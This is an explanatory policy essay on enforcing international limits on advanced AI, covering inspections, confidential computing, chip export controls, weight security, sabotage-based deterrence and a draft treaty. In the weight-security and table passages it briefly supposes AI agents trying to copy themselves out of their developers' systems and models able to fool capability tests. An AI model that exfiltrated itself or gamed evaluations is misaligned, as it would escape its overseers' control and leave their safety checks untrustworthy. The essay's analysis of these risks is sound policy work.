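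Inspectors get a second chance to detect secret research when a team tries to scale it up. Many ideas that work in small experiments work less well in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a large cluster to test its discoveries. If all large clusters are monitored, reviewers can look for undeclared training methods. This would not catch the original research, but it could stop the team from using its results at large scale, where they matter most.

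Automation could remove much of this advantage. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the research, the project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. A hidden data centre would then be even more dangerous. Scher considers such sites the hardest problem. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and the risk grows with the number of people they watch.

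### What an inspection gives away

A state that opens its laboratories to prove compliance may also expose its secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. Each side wants enough access to be sure the other is complying, but that much access may reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. If no inspection can confirm compliance without revealing those weaknesses, the two sides keep arming.

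In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. According to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks. The suspicion that inspections are used for spying is sometimes justified. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

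The trade-off is mild for some facts about AI and severe for others. Baker and colleagues consider the locations of data centres less sensitive than their contents, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The trade-off is most severe for model weights, because an inspector who copied them would have the whole model, whereas seeing a missile does not give an inspector the missile.

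Privacy-preserving checks are meant to answer the inspectors' question and reveal nothing else. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, the two sides share a small data centre. The inspecting side supplies and runs the chips, so it knows the test is genuine. The inspected side brings its model and controls everything that leaves the building. The chips run a test that both sides accept, and only the result leaves, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail". Confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips, is meant to do the same without a special building. It keeps the model and the test questions encrypted and releases them only to a program both sides have approved. AISI has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic.

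Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, but Ansari counts cryptographic proof of a whole training run among the least mature mechanisms. The hardware is also a weakness. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology in 2024, according to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues. A shared data centre avoids some of these problems because each side guards what it cares about, though both must still make sure that the other has not tampered with the equipment.

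### Which lines inspectors could check today

States could already verify a complete shutdown of a known data centre, because idle chips draw no power and cameras would show anyone restarting or removing them. They could also verify a cap of around 10²⁶ FLOP fairly well if they gave inspectors access to large data centres, including the records and code of big jobs. Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often make up for missing technology. A site big enough to break the cap within a few months would be difficult, though not impossible, to hide.

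Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could check declared sites but could not be confident of finding every undeclared one. They also could not verify that everyone stays within the 16-chip limit. Auditors could verify waiting periods, research limits and human approval requirements only inside laboratories that let them in, and even there they would have to judge what counts as forbidden work. Verifying a limit on a model's abilities requires access to the model and tests that it cannot fool, and no such tests exist yet. A ban on superintelligence would require the same access and tests, unless it included a compute limit.

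The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have not yet arranged any such checks. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that their new dialogue and incident channel have no verification mechanism. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but that neither side has explained how this will work. That promise would be harder to check than a cap on training, because an inspector would have to examine the software inside a rival's weapons.

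## Stopping those who refuse or cheat

Governments need ways to stop breaches as well as detect them. They can reward states for joining an agreement, deny outsiders the chips and model weights they need, sabotage a forbidden project or, as a last resort, bomb it. Rewards work only on rogue actors who want them, denial only on those who need the goods, and attacks only on those who fear them.

| Remedy | Whom it can reach | Whom it misses |
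|---|---|---|
| Rewards for joining, trade measures | States that need foreign chips or markets | States that make their own chips, terrorists, AI agents |
| Export controls on chips | States that refuse to join, groups that break away | Parties that already own chips, anyone who only runs a published model |
| Protection of weights | Thieves, disloyal staff, agents trying to copy themselves | Anyone using published weights |
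| Sabotage and force | States and companies with large data centres | Hidden projects, small groups |
| Defence against attacks | Everyone, by limiting the damage they do | It does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model |

### Rewards for joining and costs of staying out

The Montreal Protocol shows how trade can draw states into an agreement. In 1990 its parties banned imports of CFCs from non-parties, and in 1993 they banned exports to them. They later stopped buying refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from non-parties as well. A country outside the protocol therefore lost customers and suppliers, and it lost more with every state that joined. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it kept to the protocol's limits. In 1990 the parties also agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and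 every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues applies the same idea to chips. Its parties would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between parties, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a country could join, build up an industry and then leave. Parties could keep running today's AI models on monitored chips and might also receive security guarantees. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips located in those countries, but the parties could withdraw that access too.

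Most states would give up very little by accepting such an offer. But a state that expects superintelligence to make it dominant would give up far more than the makers of CFCs did, since those companies could switch to substitutes. Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most sanctions, though the deal unravelled after the United States left it in 2018. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 but has kept building weapons.

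Rewards can also go to individuals. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so they would not sell their skills abroad. A ban on AI research would put thousands of well-paid specialists out of work, and paying them would be a cheap way to keep them from joining laboratories in countries that refused the agreement.

### Keeping chips from outsiders

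The United States already denies chips to its rival China, though not to enforce a red line. Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 and similar chips there. Chinese developers responded by renting computing power abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely. According to an Institute for Progress forecast reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would have come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips.

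A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop the renting. Suppliers and operators now need an American licence if a data centre abroad gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in place when it took effect and access through intermediaries. Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and the four Asian countries now need licences too, with some exceptions. Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

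The threshold is too high to enforce the limit in the draft agreement. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 750 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, although they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A company could apparently also rent just under 750 from each of several unlinked data centres. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the responsible agency used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over such rentals.

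Early reports suggest that the rule will slow Chinese developers but not stop them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive in the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe and for Chinese chips. These forecasts come from inside a company with an interest in the outcome, and the rule is less than three weeks old.

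The rule's effect is harder to isolate because American companies are also trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. Z.ai's next flagship was already late, partly because of those efforts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the efforts against distillation to hurt minor updates first, and the computing limits to hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Denial also fails if one supplier doesn't take part. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil.

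Smugglers get some banned chips past the controls. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that $1 billion worth entered China in a few months of 2025. That would buy about 32,000 H100s at that year's legal price of about $31,000 each, though smugglers presumably charge more. If all 32,000 were in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

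The controls were aimed at Chinese laboratories, but they have probably also helped to supply criminals and terrorists with capable models. Chinese companies that lack the chips to serve their own customers have a reason to publish their weights, because foreign firms with better hardware can then run the models for them. Mint calls this "an end-run round hardware bans".

### How denial can drive a rival away

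China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after Washington released the rule. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the ministry complained the restrictions broke understandings between the two leaders. The restrictions also came days before the governments were due to hold their first talks on AI safety. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen and, Udinmwen reports, agreed on human involvement in major military decisions, so the dispute did not end all cooperation. But that agreement required little of either side, and a joint limit on training would need far more trust.

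The longer-term risk is that China stops needing foreign chips. Shares in its largest chip maker rose by as much as 9% after the announcement because investors expected more demand for Chinese products. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, while China becomes less vulnerable to restrictions over time. If that happens, a future agreement will lose its best means of pressure on China, and inspectors will have a second chip industry to monitor.

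The Montreal Protocol's trade measures avoided much of this problem because a country could end them by joining. China cannot end the American controls by promising to respect a red line. It would have a reason to negotiate if Washington offered to relax them in return for verified limits on training. President Trump would first have to want an agreement and accept a smaller American lead.

### Guarding the weights

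Controls on chips achieve little against someone who steals a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. Companies can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days to copy out, which gives guards time to notice, although thieves can compress the file first. The same limit would hinder an AI agent trying to copy itself out, but it does not help with weights that a developer has chosen to publish.

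### Deterrence by sabotage

Once a state has its own chips, researchers and model weights, its rivals can't deny it what it needs to build advanced AI, but they can still threaten to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. They argue that a state building superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could either lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. They conclude that rivals will disable the project before it is finished, and that a government that understands this will not start one.

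They describe five steps, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. Spies read developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly spoil the training, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the same targets.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

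Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building data centres underground, which would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost several hundred billion dollars.

The threat of sabotage deters only under certain conditions. Each side has to know how the other will respond at each step, or it may mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments have to keep large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes, which might not respond to threats. They should build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also have to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to make this easier, because a state that fears an attack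 has a reason to admit inspectors.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that these conditions will hold. Their first concern is that deterrence needs a line that both sides know about and rivals can monitor, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to respond to any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". China could see such a bid in every large American training run. A government could learn from a published list what will happen to it, but not which projects will trigger those responses, so MAIM needs a red line and cannot replace one.

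Hidden projects are another difficulty, because rivals have to discover a project, decide what to do and strike before it succeeds. The largest sites could complete a forbidden run within a month, and a little further training of an existing model might take less time and be much harder to see. Barnett and Scher accept that states could improve their chances by allowing each other to fly over their territory, as under the Treaty on Open Skies, or by dismantling data centres so that a forbidden project would take longer. But states that cooperated this closely would already have most of an ordinary arms-control agreement.

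Sabotage also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for foreign spies to observe and disrupt their work. Laboratories would fix each weakness after an attack, so saboteurs might run out of methods. Covert sabotage may also not deter developers at all, since those who blame a software fault for a failed training run will try again.

The size of the prize makes deterrence harder. Suppose that a government gains G if its project succeeds and loses C if its rivals wreck it, which they manage with probability q. It has reason to hold back only if

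q × C > (1 − q) × G, that is, if q > G ÷ (G + C)

If the gain and the loss are equal, rivals need a better than even chance of success to deter a government. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need a chance above 90%. Threatening targets outside AI increases the loss, but also the risk of war. A government that fears losing control of its own AI will expect a smaller gain, so it is easier to deter.

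Past sabotage has mostly just delayed its targets. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium, and both countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do. Barnett and Scher therefore think this arrangement carries a high risk of war. They add that it would not stop two countries that trusted each other from rushing towards superintelligence for economic reasons. Sabotage is least credible against the United States and China, the two governments most able to cross the line, and most credible against a large, visible project in a weaker state.

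### Force under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues also allow sabotage and military strikes, but they put them into a treaty with a defined trigger and a procedure.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A project that a rival finds unacceptably risky | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence that breaks the treaty's limits |
| Who decides | Each state for itself | Each party for itself, with a review by the Executive Council |
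| First response | Spying and covert sabotage | Questions and sanctions, except in an emergency |
| Harshest response | Wider hostilities | Strikes on AI hardware, without annexation or regime change |
| Retaliation | Clear signals should make it less likely | Parties promise not to retaliate against a justified strike |

A party accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. A state that used force would have to name its targets publicly, as soon as security allowed, and state the conditions under which it would stop. Under the draft, a party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then worked on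 superintelligence.

These clauses answer the objection about unclear tripwires better than MAIM does, because a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is more precise than a "bid for dominance". They are weakest against the most powerful members, because a short-notice inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, and the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The promise not to retaliate binds only the parties, so a state that never joined could treat a strike as an act of war. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not accept a data centre as one.

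Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that clear rules strengthen the deterrent and make it harder to abuse. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own laboratories would probably be worried enough to act against others. This is plausible for sanctions but much less certain for an air strike on a nuclear power. A rogue government might gamble that nobody would order such a strike.

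### Small groups with open weights

None of these measures works against a small group that has downloaded a dangerous model. The weights of a leading open model fit in the memory of about 13 H100s. A cluster that small draws too little power to stand out, and the group may not own it. The group also has no exports to sanction and no large data centre to sabotage. Barnett and Scher point out that threats do not deter a terrorist who is willing to die. Governments can act on the developer before it publishes the weights, but afterwards they can only try to make attacks fail or do less harm.

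Some defences work at a bottleneck that attackers have to pass through. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers, which Barnett and Scher think would reduce some biological risks at little cost. In cybersecurity, developers can give defenders early access to a new model, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. Open-weight models have recently lagged behind the leading models by roughly four months, so defenders have about that long to prepare for each new level of ability.

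Four months is enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser, but many hospitals and water companies run old software that they update more slowly. Developing a vaccine takes longer still. The first fully tested Covid vaccine won approval in a Western country nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. Masks, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment help against pathogens nobody has identified yet, but governments have to pay for them in advance.

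Scher and colleagues consider such measures worthwhile but insufficient. Attackers may have an advantage at first even where defenders would eventually win, and some weapons may always be easier to use than to stop. Defences would have to work against every catastrophic technology, since an attacker needs only one that gets through. This is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone, but resilience still matters because models that people have already downloaded will remain in circulation under any agreement.

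### Doing without a red line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University would make resilience the main policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They expect attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers to fail as training becomes cheaper. They also think such restrictions would make society more fragile, since a flaw in one of the few permitted models would affect everyone who depended on it. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by building safeguards into the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraudulent message when it arrives.

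Their argument is strong for fraud and most cybercrime, where people can learn from many small failures. But it assumes that dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for society to adapt and that no single failure will be irreversible. Supporters of red lines reject both assumptions. Events in 2026 partly support each side. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but slow-moving organisations did not protect anyone from the agents.

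The American administration relies on staying ahead. Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States should not share its technology with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. A lead gives American defenders the best tools first and keeps an authoritarian rival from setting the terms. If the lead is large enough, a government can also give up some of it to work on safety without falling behind.

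Hendrycks and colleagues think that this strategy is self-defeating if the goal is superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot a giant national project in the American desert, and China would be more likely to attack it than to wait to become permanently inferior. A lead also offers no protection against a laboratory's own agents, which run on the newest models, or against criminals who download Chinese models. It improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down, which Trump has ruled out.

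### Who would have to be watched

Governments could abuse the powers that enforcement gives them. A government could use the draft agreement's records of chips, training runs and researchers against dissidents or the competitors of companies it favours. Scher and colleagues admit this danger and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since the surveillance would start now.

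The burden depends mostly on how many people and machines inspectors have to watch. The top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, but Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged 1% of the people it covered would cast suspicion on 50 innocent people in the first group, but 100,000 in a population of ten million. Watching a few large companies resembles supervising nuclear power plants, while watching everyone who can program would require something like a police state.

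Abandoning the red line might not reduce surveillance. If anyone could run a model capable of designing a virus, governments would face pressure to monitor ordinary users and laboratories, and Barnett and Scher list surveillance among the ways to prevent harm in such a world. An early limit on a few developers could therefore be less intrusive. But this advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, because inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.
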